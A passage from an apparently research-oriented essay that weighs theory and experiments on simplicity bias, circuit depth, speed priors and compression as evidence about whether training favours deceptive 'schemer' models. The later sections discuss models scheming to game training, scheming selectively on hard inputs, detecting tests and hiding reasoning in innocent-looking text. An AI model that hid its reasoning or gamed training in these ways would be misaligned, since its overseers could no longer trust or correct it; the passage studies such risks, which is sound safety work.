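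Zhou and colleagues suggest, as a toy model, that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data. This is the second premise of Hubinger's argument, with RASP-L as the programming language. One testable prediction is that a transformer trained on short inputs should succeed on long ones if the shortest program that fits the short inputs is also correct for long ones.

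They trained transformers from scratch on seven tasks. Four have simple RASP-L programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a list without repeats. The networks did well on these tasks even when inputs were longer than any in training. Networks trained on counts of up to 60 numbers were almost perfect at 150. The researchers found no simple program for the other three tasks, which were addition, parity (whether the number of ones is odd) and copying a list with repeats, and the networks failed to generalize to longer inputs on these. Copying is trivial in Python whether or not the list has repeats. In RASP-L, a program can copy a list without repeats by finding the current symbol in the original and taking the one after it, but this fails when a symbol occurs twice.

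Most of these results concern whether a program exists rather than how long it is. Addition is a better test of length. Zhou and colleagues added markers that show which digits belong together, which makes a RASP-L program possible. The program is short if the network writes the last digit of the sum first, because each step needs only the carry from the step before. It is much longer if the network writes the first digit first, because the network must then work out whether a carry will arrive from far to the right. In tests on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries, most networks that wrote the last digit first succeeded once they were trained on sums of more than 40 digits, while all those that wrote the first digit first failed.

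Networks also learned the longer program, which adds in the usual order, when the researchers included many more long carries in the training data. Their explanation is that random sums rarely have long carries, so a shorter but incorrect program fits them. The shortest program that fits therefore depends on the data as well as the language.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, put the idea on a firmer footing with C-RASP, a fully defined language based on counting. The following program, adapted from theirs, checks whether a string of a's and b's contains "ab":

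```
A(i) = number of positions j ≤ i with j = i − 1 and letter a at j
P(i) = A(i) ≥ 1
Q(i) = letter b at i, and P(i)
C(i) = number of positions j ≤ i where Q(j) is true
L(i) = C(i) ≥ 1
```

The first two lines check whether the letter just before position i is an a. The third marks each position where "ab" ends, the fourth counts these positions, and the fifth checks whether there is at least one. The program accepts the string if L is true at the last position. On "bab", Q is true only at position 3, so C(3) = 1 and the program accepts.

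Python does the same with `"ab" in s`, but the languages also differ in which tasks they can express at all. Consider strings of a's, b's and e's in which the last letter other than e is a b. Python can check this with the 27-character expression `s.rstrip("e").endswith("b")`, and the task belongs to the simplest class in the standard classification of formal languages. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can do it, even with periodic patterns and nearby positions allowed. But C-RASP can check whether a string consists of a's, then equally many b's, then equally many c's, a task that the standard classification puts in a harder class.

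Their main theorem concerns an idealised form of training. For each length n, the procedure chooses a transformer that almost minimises a penalty among those that are correct on every input of length up to n/2. If the target function has a C-RASP program of the permitted kind, then for all large enough n the chosen transformer is correct on every input of length up to n. This holds because the penalty leaves only finitely many possible algorithms, and each wrong one fails on some input that training includes once n is large enough.

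The penalty adds up the numbers of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, several measures of the size of the weights, and a term that discourages attention between distant positions. It does not measure program length, so the theorem shows that having a program at all matters, but not that training prefers the shorter of two programs. The theorem also assumes perfect knowledge of the target on all short inputs, and it does not model SGD.

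Experiments nevertheless agree well with the theory. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The networks succeeded on the 13 of 17 formal languages that have C-RASP programs and failed on the four that provably have none. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern for training lengths of up to 200 and test lengths of up to 500, across different random starting parameters. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) offers an explanation based on other measures of simplicity. A transformer can represent a function outside C-RASP for short inputs, but longer inputs require a larger network or larger weights, so a bias towards simpler solutions would work against learning such a function.

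Program size does enter some later theorems. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) bounds how long the training strings must be to tell apart any two programs in a restricted two-layer class. The bound grows with the size of the constants in the programs and, much faster, with the number of attention heads, so larger programs may need longer examples. But *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can compute such a bound for C-RASP as a whole. A computable bound does exist for a fragment of C-RASP as powerful as transformers with fixed numerical precision, but it is exponential. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reduces it to a polynomial by measuring the strings in compressed form.

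A short program may still be hard to learn. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer with random parameters mixes many computations chaotically, so a short RASP program for a task does not imply that training will find it easily. The suitable language also depends on the architecture. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) studies networks that apply the same layers repeatedly. Addition, parity and copying with repeats all have programs in the extended language that matches these networks, and the looped networks handled longer inputs better than networks without looping.

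RASP-L and C-RASP predict success on small symbolic tasks far better than Python length would, but they have no primitives for coins or instructions, and nobody has written either goal as a program in them. A large pretrained model also has concepts that an untrained transformer lacks, and Ebtekar and colleagues allow q to include a model's trained weights. The language that makes one goal shorter than another would then come partly from the model's earlier training.

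## Limits on time, depth and circuit size

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the length of a program but not on its running time. An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass takes the same number of steps however hard the input is. A network can therefore be unable to compute a function that has a very short program, because the program runs for too many steps.

An extreme example is the function that adds BusyBeaver(9) to its input. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. BusyBeaver(9) is the largest number of steps that any such machine with nine internal states and two symbols takes on an empty tape, counting only machines that eventually stop. The rules of the machine that takes this many steps fit in 108 bits, so a program of a few lines can run it, count its steps and add the total to the input. Nobody knows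 which machine this is, but K depends only on whether a short program exists. BusyBeaver(9) has far more digits than the observable universe has atoms, so no network could write out the answer.

### Charging a program for its time

One remedy is a deadline. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, define the time-bounded complexity of a string x as

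Kᵗ(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x within t steps }.

A program that misses the deadline doesn't count at all, however short it is.

Leonid Levin's measure, written Kt, charges for time instead of forbidding it:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t(p, x) },

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. Doubling the running time costs as much as one extra bit of program. The logarithm reflects the cost of searching for a program. Imagine a search that works in phases and, in phase i, runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that p prints x in phase i exactly when |p| + log₂ t(p, x) is at most i. So Kt(x) says roughly how far a systematic search must go before it finds x. Unlike K, it is computable, as *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) notes.

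Levin's complexity measure adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so even a very long running time adds few bits. A program that runs for a million years at a billion steps per second takes about 3 × 10²² steps, which adds about 75 bits.

A speed prior turns this idea into probabilities. Solomonoff induction gives a program of length |p| the weight 2^(−|p|). Filan and colleagues also divide by the running time, so that a string x gets the total weight

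S(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x),

summed over all programs that print x. All the strings that no program can print within t steps then share a probability of at most 1/t. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior of 2002 is slightly different. Up to a constant factor, it gives each program the weight 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x), so length counts double.

Suppose program A has 100 bits and takes 2⁴⁰ steps, while program B has 120 bits and takes 2¹⁰ steps. Solomonoff's prior gives A about a million times the weight of B. The prior of Filan and colleagues gives B about a thousand times the weight of A, and Schmidhuber's gives A about a thousand times the weight of B. A preference for programs that are both short and fast is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how to trade off bits against steps.

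### A hash and a lookup table

Circuits model a neural network more closely. A Boolean circuit consists of gates that compute AND, OR or NOT, connected by wires that run from the inputs to the output without looping back. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps the circuit needs when as many gates as possible work in parallel.

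A function can have a short program and need enormous depth. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input into 256 bits that look random. Python's standard library includes it, so apart from an import, 45 characters are enough to apply it a million times:

`for _ in range(10**6): x = sha256(x).digest()`

That is 360 bits. But each hash has 64 rounds, and each round depends on the result of the one before, so the whole computation takes 64 million successive rounds. Nobody has found a shortcut or proved that none exists. If every layer of a 100-layer network could carry out a full round, one pass would complete about one and a half of the million hashes.

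A function that gives a random yes-or-no answer to each string of 10 bits can be written as a table of 1,024 bits, and almost certainly no program much shorter than that can produce the table. Yet a circuit can compute the answer in very few steps. For each of the roughly 512 inputs whose answer is yes, the circuit has a group of gates that outputs 1 for that input alone, and it combines the groups with OR. A neural network can do the same with a single hidden layer of about 512 units and about 6,000 parameters. Each unit counts how many of the 10 bits match its pattern, subtracts 9, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

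| | Hash applied a million times | Random table on 10 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | 360 bits in Python | About 1,024 bits |
| Depth of the obvious circuit | More than 64 million | 14, with two inputs per gate |
| Size of the obvious circuit | Roughly 10¹¹ gates | About 5,000 gates |

The hash is simpler by program length, but the table is simpler by depth and size. In a language without a built-in hash, the hash program would need perhaps a kilobyte to define it and would be longer than this table. A random table on 20 input bits would still be longer than that program, because it takes about a million bits to write down, yet a network can store it in one hidden layer.

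### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists describe the power of transformers with a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem belongs to TC⁰ if circuits can solve it with a depth that stays fixed as the input gets longer and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The circuits may use AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as gates that take a majority vote among any number of inputs. Goldberg and colleagues describe these circuits as a discrete analogue of neural networks.

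A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass, provided that the number of bits in its arithmetic grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reviews the proofs. The basic method is to replace each part of a layer with a small circuit of constant depth and join the circuits together. The circuits need majority gates because attention averages over many positions. If the number of bits stays constant, the transformer can solve only a smaller class of problems, for which circuits without majority gates are enough. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) concludes that such a transformer cannot count once inputs are long enough.

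The upper limit is also exact for a slightly idealised transformer that receives extra blank symbols after its input, which carry no information but give the network more positions to compute in. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) that these padded transformers can solve every problem in TC⁰.

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps two cups at a time. Finding where the ball ends up after any number of swaps is probably outside TC⁰, and so is deciding whether a path connects two points in a road network. Nobody has proved this, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The claim that fixed-depth transformers can't solve these problems therefore rests on widely held conjectures.

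It also concerns inputs of unlimited length. For shorter inputs, a moderate number of layers can be enough, because a network can combine steps in pairs. It merges swaps 1 and 2 into one rearrangement of the cups, swaps 3 and 4 into another, and so on, then merges the results in the same way. Ten rounds of merging handle 1,024 swaps. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculate that 32 layers are enough for strings of up to 107 symbols in problems like the cups, and for road networks with up to 128 points. With 80 layers, the limits rise to about 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion points. Some setting of the parameters can reach these limits, but training may not find it.

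A transformer's depth can grow with the input if it repeats the same block of layers. When the number of repetitions is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, it can solve both the cup problem and the road problem at any length. With padding and up to some power of that logarithm in repetitions, these looped transformers can solve exactly the problems that computers can solve very quickly by working in parallel. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that numerical precision still matters, since looped transformers with constant precision correspond to circuits without majority gates. This much looping would not help with the iterated hash, because nobody knows how to combine two hashes into one faster step.

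A transformer can do more computation if it writes intermediate steps. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) per pass, and each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass. A chain of thought is a series of tokens that the model writes before its answer. If the chain's length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model stays within TC⁰. If the chain's length may grow as any fixed power of the input's length, Kolaitis and Sengupta report, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine and writes down what the machine does at each step. To find which symbol the machine reads next, the transformer adds up the machine's past movements to get its current place on the tape, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what it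 wrote.

### Simple in text, complex in a single pass

With a chain of thought, a model can solve the cup problem using only a rule for one swap. This rule fits in a table of 50 entries, one for each combination of the 10 possible swaps and the ball's five possible positions. For each swap, the model looks up the ball's new position and writes it down.

To follow 1,000 swaps in a single pass, the network must merge whole rearrangements of five cups. There are 120 of these, so a table for merging any two has 14,400 entries. An ordinary transformer has separate parameters in each layer, so it needs a copy of the merging rule for each of the ten rounds. A network whose weights contain only the one-swap rule can solve the problem step by step in text but fail in a single pass. The solution's complexity therefore depends on how the model runs as well as on its weights.

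Large models also perform much better when they can write out their reasoning before answering. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without allowing any written reasoning before the answer. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question at which the best models succeed half the time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Earlier work found a doubling time of about six months for software tasks on which models may reason in text. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gain in capability since GPT-4 to written reasoning rather than to better single passes.

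Filler text alone helps much less. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer maths problems immediately. Adding meaningless text, such as a list of numbers, before the answer raised its score from 45% to 51%. This fits the theory, since filler allows more parallel computation but no more sequential steps.

### What a limited observer can learn

A time limit affects which patterns a learner can detect as well as which functions it can compute. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data. They consider all programs P that assign probabilities to possible datasets and run within a time limit T. For a random dataset X, they choose the program P* that minimises

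|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program. The epiplexity of the data is the length of P*, which counts the bits of pattern. The time-bounded entropy is the value of the second term for P*, which counts the bits that look random to this observer.

The output of a pseudorandom generator shows why the time limit matters. Such a generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. With a 256-bit seed and a million bits of output, K is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator. Kᵗ is low too for any reasonable deadline, because the generator runs quickly. But an observer without the seed can't find it in a reasonable time. Finzi and colleagues prove, assuming that secure generators exist, that for observers limited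 to polynomial time the time-bounded entropy is almost as large as the output, while the epiplexity is close to constant. A program can therefore be short and fast and still be useless to a learner that can't find it. (Gradient descent also misses some short functions that do not involve cryptography, as a later section describes.)

Limited computation can also make the best available program longer. In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules determine which cells of a grid are alive at the next step. An observer with enough computing power can predict the grid by running the rules. An observer with less does better with a longer program that describes the shapes that emerge, such as gliders that move across the grid, even though these shapes aren't in the rules. A short program can also reproduce the network of the game-playing system AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned without human games, so the program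 needs only the rules and the training algorithm. By the standard of K, then, everything the network learned about strategy adds almost no information. Finzi and colleagues consider this conclusion plainly wrong for a large network that plays better than any human.

The theory of epiplexity does not yet explain how much structure real data contain. Its proofs show only that epiplexity sometimes grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size, which is far less than the estimates for some natural data. Epiplexity also measures the structure in a dataset, so it cannot distinguish the complexity of two goals that lead to the same data.

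### Speed and simplicity as separate pressures

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger distinguishes simplicity from speed, the amount of computation needed to run an algorithm. The schemer's shorter goal takes fewer bits to store in the weights, but its extra reasoning requires more computation each time it runs. He therefore expects a bias towards short algorithms to favour the schemer and a bias towards fast ones to disfavour it.

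How much a speed bias would help depends on its form. Suppose a schemer's goal is 20 bits shorter and its extra reasoning makes it run 10% longer. Under Levin's measure, the extra time adds log₂ 1.1, or about 0.14 bits. The schemer would have to run about a million times longer to lose its advantage. Hubinger notes that the limit on computation in machine learning has traditionally been a hard cap set by the size of the model. Under a hard cap, the extra reasoning rules the schemer out if it doesn't fit in the model and otherwise carries no direct penalty.

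Hubinger sees some hope in a bias towards speed but doubts that developers could use one without hurting performance. He argues that larger models do better because they have enough computation to use simpler algorithms. He also cites a translation experiment that varied network size. The smallest networks that could fit the training data almost perfectly did worst on new data, and larger ones did better again. He concludes that selecting for the least computation gives poor results.

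This evidence is weaker than it looks because the experiment varied the number of parameters. In an ordinary transformer, adding parameters increases both storage and computation per pass, so the experiment can't separate the two. The evidence counts just as much against choosing the network with the fewest parameters, which is close to the notion of simplicity that Carlsmith prefers.

The lookup table is a better reason to doubt that speed alone is a good guide. A network that memorises its training examples can be very shallow, but it has learned nothing about other inputs. Hubinger says that almost every proposed alternative to a simplicity bias ends up favouring something like a lookup table.

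He finds a bias towards low average computation more promising. A single forward pass uses the same amount of computation for every input, but a chain of thought can be short for easy inputs and long for hard ones. If training rewards short chains, reasoning about why to cooperate with training wastes computation on easy inputs. On hard inputs, which need long reasoning anyway, he thinks scheming could still be the easiest route. The model might therefore scheme on some inputs and not on others.

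The hard limit on computation in a single pass may also matter in practice. Ward and colleagues suggest that three minutes of human reasoning might be enough to judge whether a situation is a test, but probably not enough to decide to game training. Their figure is a lower bound on what models can do without visible reasoning, and a model could also spread hidden reasoning across innocent-looking text.

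## Minimum description length and how far trained networks compress

Minimum description length (MDL) scores a model together with a dataset, whereas Kolmogorov complexity and circuit size describe a function or a string on its own. Under MDL, the best model minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data given the model. A complicated model can therefore beat a simple one if it saves enough bits on the data.

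### Paying for the model and for its errors

Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same set of bird photographs. Half show water birds, but only the sender knows which ones. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. Any model that assigns probabilities to the labels can help, because standard coding methods use about log₂(1/q) bits for a label with probability q. A label that the model predicts with near certainty therefore takes almost no bits.

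In a two-part code, the sender first transmits the model and then the labels. For a model with parameters θ, the total length is

L(θ) + Σ log₂ 1/Q_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where L(θ) is the number of bits for the parameters and Q_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label yᵢ of photograph xᵢ.

A hypothetical rule that uses only the background takes 10 bits to write down and is right 75% of the time. If the rule gives its answer a probability of 0.75, encoding a label takes 0.42 bits when the rule is right and 2 bits when it is wrong, or 0.81 bits on average. A second rule, based on beaks and feet, takes 200 bits to write down and is right 95% of the time, which lowers the average to 0.29 bits per label. The sender could also use no rule and list the labels at one bit each.

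| Photographs | List of labels | Background rule | Beak-and-feet rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 bits | 26 bits | 206 bits |
| 100 | 100 bits | 91 bits | 229 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 821 bits | 486 bits |

The list gives the shortest description for up to 52 photographs, the background rule for 53 to 361, and the more complicated rule for 362 or more. The Kolmogorov complexity of each rule does not change with the number of photographs.

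Memorising labels never compresses them, because a lookup table takes as many bits as the labels it stores. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), a study of networks that learn modular addition, likewise says that the complexity of memorising grows with the training set, while that of the general rule stays constant.

As with Solomonoff induction, more training data can't distinguish a schemer from a model with the intended goal if the two behave identically in training. MDL then compares only the description lengths of the two models, so the result again depends on the choice of description language.

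However, if the simpler goal causes even rare errors in training, enough data can outweigh its simplicity. Suppose it takes 20 fewer bits to describe than the alternative, but its errors add an average of 0.001 bits per training example to the description of the data. An ideal MDL learner would abandon it after 20,000 examples.

### Three ways to send a network

The obvious two-part code for a network lists its weights. At the usual 32 bits per weight, a network with a million parameters takes 32 million bits. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares this with the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. Those labels take only 166,000 bits to send without a model, so the weights take about 200 times as many bits as the labels the network is supposed to compress.

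The variational code saves bits on weights that need not be exact. Suppose a weight can take 1,024 values, so that naming one takes 10 bits, and any of 64 neighbouring values would work equally well. The sender lets 6 bits of some other message determine which of the 64 to use. Once the receiver has decoded the labels, they can repeat the training, find the same 64 values and read the 6 bits off the sender's choice. The weight has cost 10 bits and carried 6 bits of something else, for a net cost of 4. This is the "bits back" argument. In general, the sender and receiver agree on a distribution α over weights in advance, and the sender draws the weights from a distribution β that suits the data. The length is

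KL(β‖α) + the average cost of the labels under weights drawn from β,

where KL(β‖α) is the average of log₂(β/α) over draws from β. In the example it is log₂(1,024/64) = 4. The result depends on α, which may seem arbitrary, though *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that asymptotically optimal codes of this kind exist for transformers.

The prequential code doesn't transmit weights at all. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks, the same training procedure and the same random seed. The sender transmits a first batch of labels without help from a model. Both sides train on that batch, which keeps their networks identical, and the sender uses the trained network to encode the next batch. By the end, the receiver has all the labels and can train the final network. If the batches contain one label each, the length is

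Σ log₂ 1/Q_θᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where θᵢ₋₁ are the parameters after training on the first i − 1 labels. The code is short if the network learns to predict new labels after seeing only a few.

Blier and Ollivier compared the codes on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The lengths below are in thousands of bits. The lengths for the two-part codes count only the weights, so the full codes are longer.

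| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | Over 8,600 | Over 428,000 |
| Two-part, weights compressed | Over 400 | Over 14,000 |
| Variational | 22 to 24 | 89 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45 |

On CIFAR-10, the first two-part code and the prequential code both used networks with about 93% accuracy, but the two-part code was more than 9,000 times as long. The variational result surprised Blier and Ollivier because variational training explicitly minimises the length of its own code. The variational code worked best with small networks, and the best one for CIFAR-10 classified fewer than 70% of new images correctly. The prequential code shows that the most accurate networks do compress their data, although the two-part and variational results alone could suggest otherwise.

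A program that outputs a list of random labels is almost never much shorter than the list. The networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiment therefore fitted the random labels without compressing them.

The prequential code encodes the labels, so its length doesn't directly give the size of the network. A common estimate of that size subtracts the code length of the labels under the final network from the prequential length. The difference, called the regret, is the extra length that comes from encoding labels while the network is still learning. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove that if the final network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is at least the description length of its parameters under a particular code. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the regret had a correlation of over 0.9 with the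 gap between training and test performance. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, call the subtraction a non-rigorous heuristic because it provides no way to compress a network and recover it. This criticism is compatible with the theorem, because the theorem's code depends on the true distribution of the labels, which nobody knows in practice, so it doesn't provide a usable compressor either.

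### Which features networks pick as data grow

Real networks might switch rules as data accumulate, like the sender with the bird photographs. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested this. Their idealised learner picks the model p that minimises

L(p) + N · D(p),

where N is the number of training examples and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label compared with using the true probabilities. As N grows, the second term dominates, and the learner moves from simple features to more predictive ones.

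The task was to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than five. The images contained up to three clues. The genuine clue was the digit's shape. The digit's colour was easier to use but usually less reliable. A watermark, a pattern of pixels at the right edge, was highly predictive, but using it required memorising a large set of arbitrary patterns.

To estimate L(p) for each clue, the researchers shuffled the other clues, trained networks on the shuffled data and computed the regret. They then trained ordinary networks on datasets of different sizes with the clues intact. To find which clue a network relied on, they shuffled one clue at a time across the test images and recorded how much accuracy fell.

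The networks switched from colour to shape at about the predicted amount of data and, in a second set of experiments, from shape to watermark. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all variants. Making the colour less reliable made the first switch happen earlier, and adding watermark patterns delayed the second. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the idealised learner switches all at once.

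In the watermark experiments, the network relied most on the digit's shape at intermediate amounts of data, and relied on it less as more data was added. A developer who wanted the network to use the shape would therefore have done better to stop adding data at that point. A bias towards simplicity favoured the intended feature in this case because the unintended one was more complex.

The agreement is impressive, but these experiments measure simplicity by something close to speed of learning. A clue counted as simple if a network could learn it from few examples. The experiments show that the speed at which networks learn each clue alone predicts which clue they use when several are present, but not that networks prefer short programs. The clues were also designed to be separable, and Marty and colleagues acknowledge that real features overlap and interact. They suggest that pretraining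 reduces how much a network must add to reach a complex solution, because it has already learned much of the necessary structure.

### Compressing a trained network

To measure how compressible a trained network is, we compress it as far as possible without raising its loss by more than a chosen tolerance ε, then count the remaining bits.

- Quantisation rounds the weights. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 32 makes the network eight times smaller.
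- Pruning removes weights that contribute little.
- Low-rank approximation replaces a table of weights with the product of two thin ones. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 has a million entries, but at rank 10 the two thin tables have only 20,000 between them.
- Subspace training fixes a small set of random directions in parameter space and lets training move the network only along those. A random seed reproduces the directions, so only the distance along each one needs storing. In earlier work that Blier and Ollivier used, 290 such numbers were enough for a small network to classify 90% of MNIST digits correctly.

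*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) relates this kind of measurement to the volume of parameter space that a solution fills, which the next section covers.

Compressed size matters in learning theory because it can guarantee performance on new data. Suppose a network compresses to C bits and the training set has m independent examples. Then, apart from small terms and with probability at least 1 − δ,

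test loss ≤ training loss + Δ · √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m),

where Δ is the range of possible losses. The reason is that few networks have short codes. If one of them fits a very large number of examples, luck is an unlikely explanation. With error rates (Δ = 1), a million examples and a network of 10,000 bits, the test error can exceed the training error by at most about 6 percentage points. If the network takes 10 million bits, the formula allows an excess of more than 100 points, which guarantees nothing. Researchers call such a bound vacuous.

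The first non-vacuous generalization bounds for language models required extreme compression. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) used the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. The bound for the original network was 70.76 bits per token, which is useless because random guessing gives 15.62. Combining subspace training with low-rank tables reduced the bound to 12.12. But the compressed network needed 10.53 bits per token on held-out text, against 4.35 for the original, and often wrote ungrammatical sentences.

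That bound counted each document as one example. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted each token instead, which gives far more examples and allows bounds for much larger networks. They evaluated Meta's LLaMA 2 models, quantised to 2 bits per weight, on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. The bound was 4.28 bits per token for the model with 7 billion parameters and 6.39 for the one with 70 billion, against 14.97 for random guessing. These models write good text, but the guarantee covers only new continuations of contexts in the dataset, not new contexts.

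*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the bound by accounting for how much the loss varies between tokens. In a typical case with 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter, the loss on new tokens exceeds the training loss by at most about 2.6 bits per token, while random guessing gives a loss of about 16 bits. For Pythia, a family of open language models, the bound improved as the models grew.

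These guarantees concern the average loss on data like the training data, so a schemer and a model with the intended goal could both satisfy them.

### From memorising to generalising

Compressed size can also reveal a change inside a network. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 113, using 20% or 30% of the possible pairs. Such networks first memorise the training pairs while failing on the rest. With suitable training, they suddenly get the rest right many steps later, a delayed improvement called grokking.

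DeMoss and colleagues compressed each network at many points during its training. They approximated it with low-rank tables, rounded the numbers and compressed the result with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor. They searched over degrees of approximation and rounding for the smallest file that kept the network's loss within the tolerance. The compressed size rose while the networks memorised and fell as they began to generalise. Networks trained without regularisation (penalties or noise that discourage complicated weights) stayed large when compressed and never generalised.

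The pattern fits MDL because memorising a fifth of the addition table takes about 17,400 bits, while the Python rule takes 72. But the networks memorised first. MDL identifies the best solution but doesn't predict whether training will find it or how long that will take.

The fall in compressed size may also partly reflect the training method. One of the penalties that DeMoss and colleagues used pushes the weight matrices towards low rank, which their compressor exploits. Even the most compressed networks were too large for the small dataset, so every generalisation bound the researchers computed was vacuous.

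With weaker compressors, the researchers would have concluded that the complexity of these networks changed little during training. When they ran bzip2 on the raw weights, the size barely changed. Rounding alone gave sizes about twice as large as the full method, and did not show the rise and fall in complexity in the addition and subtraction networks trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The full method compressed 30 to 40 times better than naive approaches.

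### A compressor gives only an upper bound

Compressing a network gives only an upper bound on its complexity, so failing to compress it doesn't show that it is complex. For example, an untrained network's weights are random numbers that a file compressor barely shortens, but a short program can regenerate them all from the random seed. Qiu and colleagues point out that a network with billions of parameters must also be highly compressible after training on just a few examples, because repeating the training from the same seed and examples reproduces its weights. Pruning, low-rank and quantisation methods would still compress those weights about as poorly as noise.

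Compressed sizes are even less reliable for comparing networks. Suppose the best available compressor shrinks one network to 70 megabytes and another to 90. The second may still have the shorter program. Compression gives only an upper bound on the length of a network's shortest program, so showing that the first network is simpler would also require a proof that the second's shortest program is longer than 70 megabytes.

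Rankings of language models change with the compressor. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues used quantisation and found that bounds for GPT-2 got worse with size, from 7.61 bits per token at 124 million parameters to 10.47 at 774 million. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues used subspace training and found that all four larger versions they tested had slightly better bounds than the smallest. The two experiments also differ in how the researchers trained the networks and counted examples, so the compressor may not explain the whole reversal.

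Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues applied both quantisation and prequential coding to the same models. The quantised size grows in proportion to the number of parameters, while the regret of the prequential code grows roughly with the square root of that number. For a billion parameters, their fitted curve gives a regret of about 19 billion bits, compared with 4 billion bits for quantisation. The prequential estimate becomes the smaller one somewhere above 20 billion parameters, which is beyond the models they measured.

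Qiu and colleagues think that both methods measure the wrong things. Quantisation encodes every parameter, whether or not it stores anything useful, and the prequential code encodes the exact training data, including details that no model could predict. Their alternative, requential coding, trains a teacher network on real data. A student network generates possible training examples, and a selection rule based on the teacher determines which one the student trains on. The code contains only these selections. Each selection takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities, so it takes almost none when they already match. A receiver who has the selections and the random seed can repeat the student's training without access to the teacher.

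The requential code needs about 1 bit per parameter for language models trained with an efficient balance of size and data, and it is often orders of magnitude shorter than the prequential code. Among models with equal loss, larger ones can compress to much smaller sizes under this code, whereas quantisation gives the opposite ranking. The code describes a student that imitates the teacher, so it does not reproduce the teacher's exact weights, and it too gives only an upper bound on description length.

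### Facts, skills and goals in one total

Even an exact total would not give the complexity of a goal, because a network's weights also hold its knowledge and skills. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained networks on random data, which left nothing to generalise, and estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method on small transformers and got about 0.8, so the figure depends on the set-up. For facts, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from earlier work.

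At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can hold 3.6 billion bits. The larger of Hubinger's two hypothetical gaps between goals, 10,000 bits, is about three millionths of that. A slightly different tolerance or rounding scheme could change the compressed size by far more than 10,000 bits.

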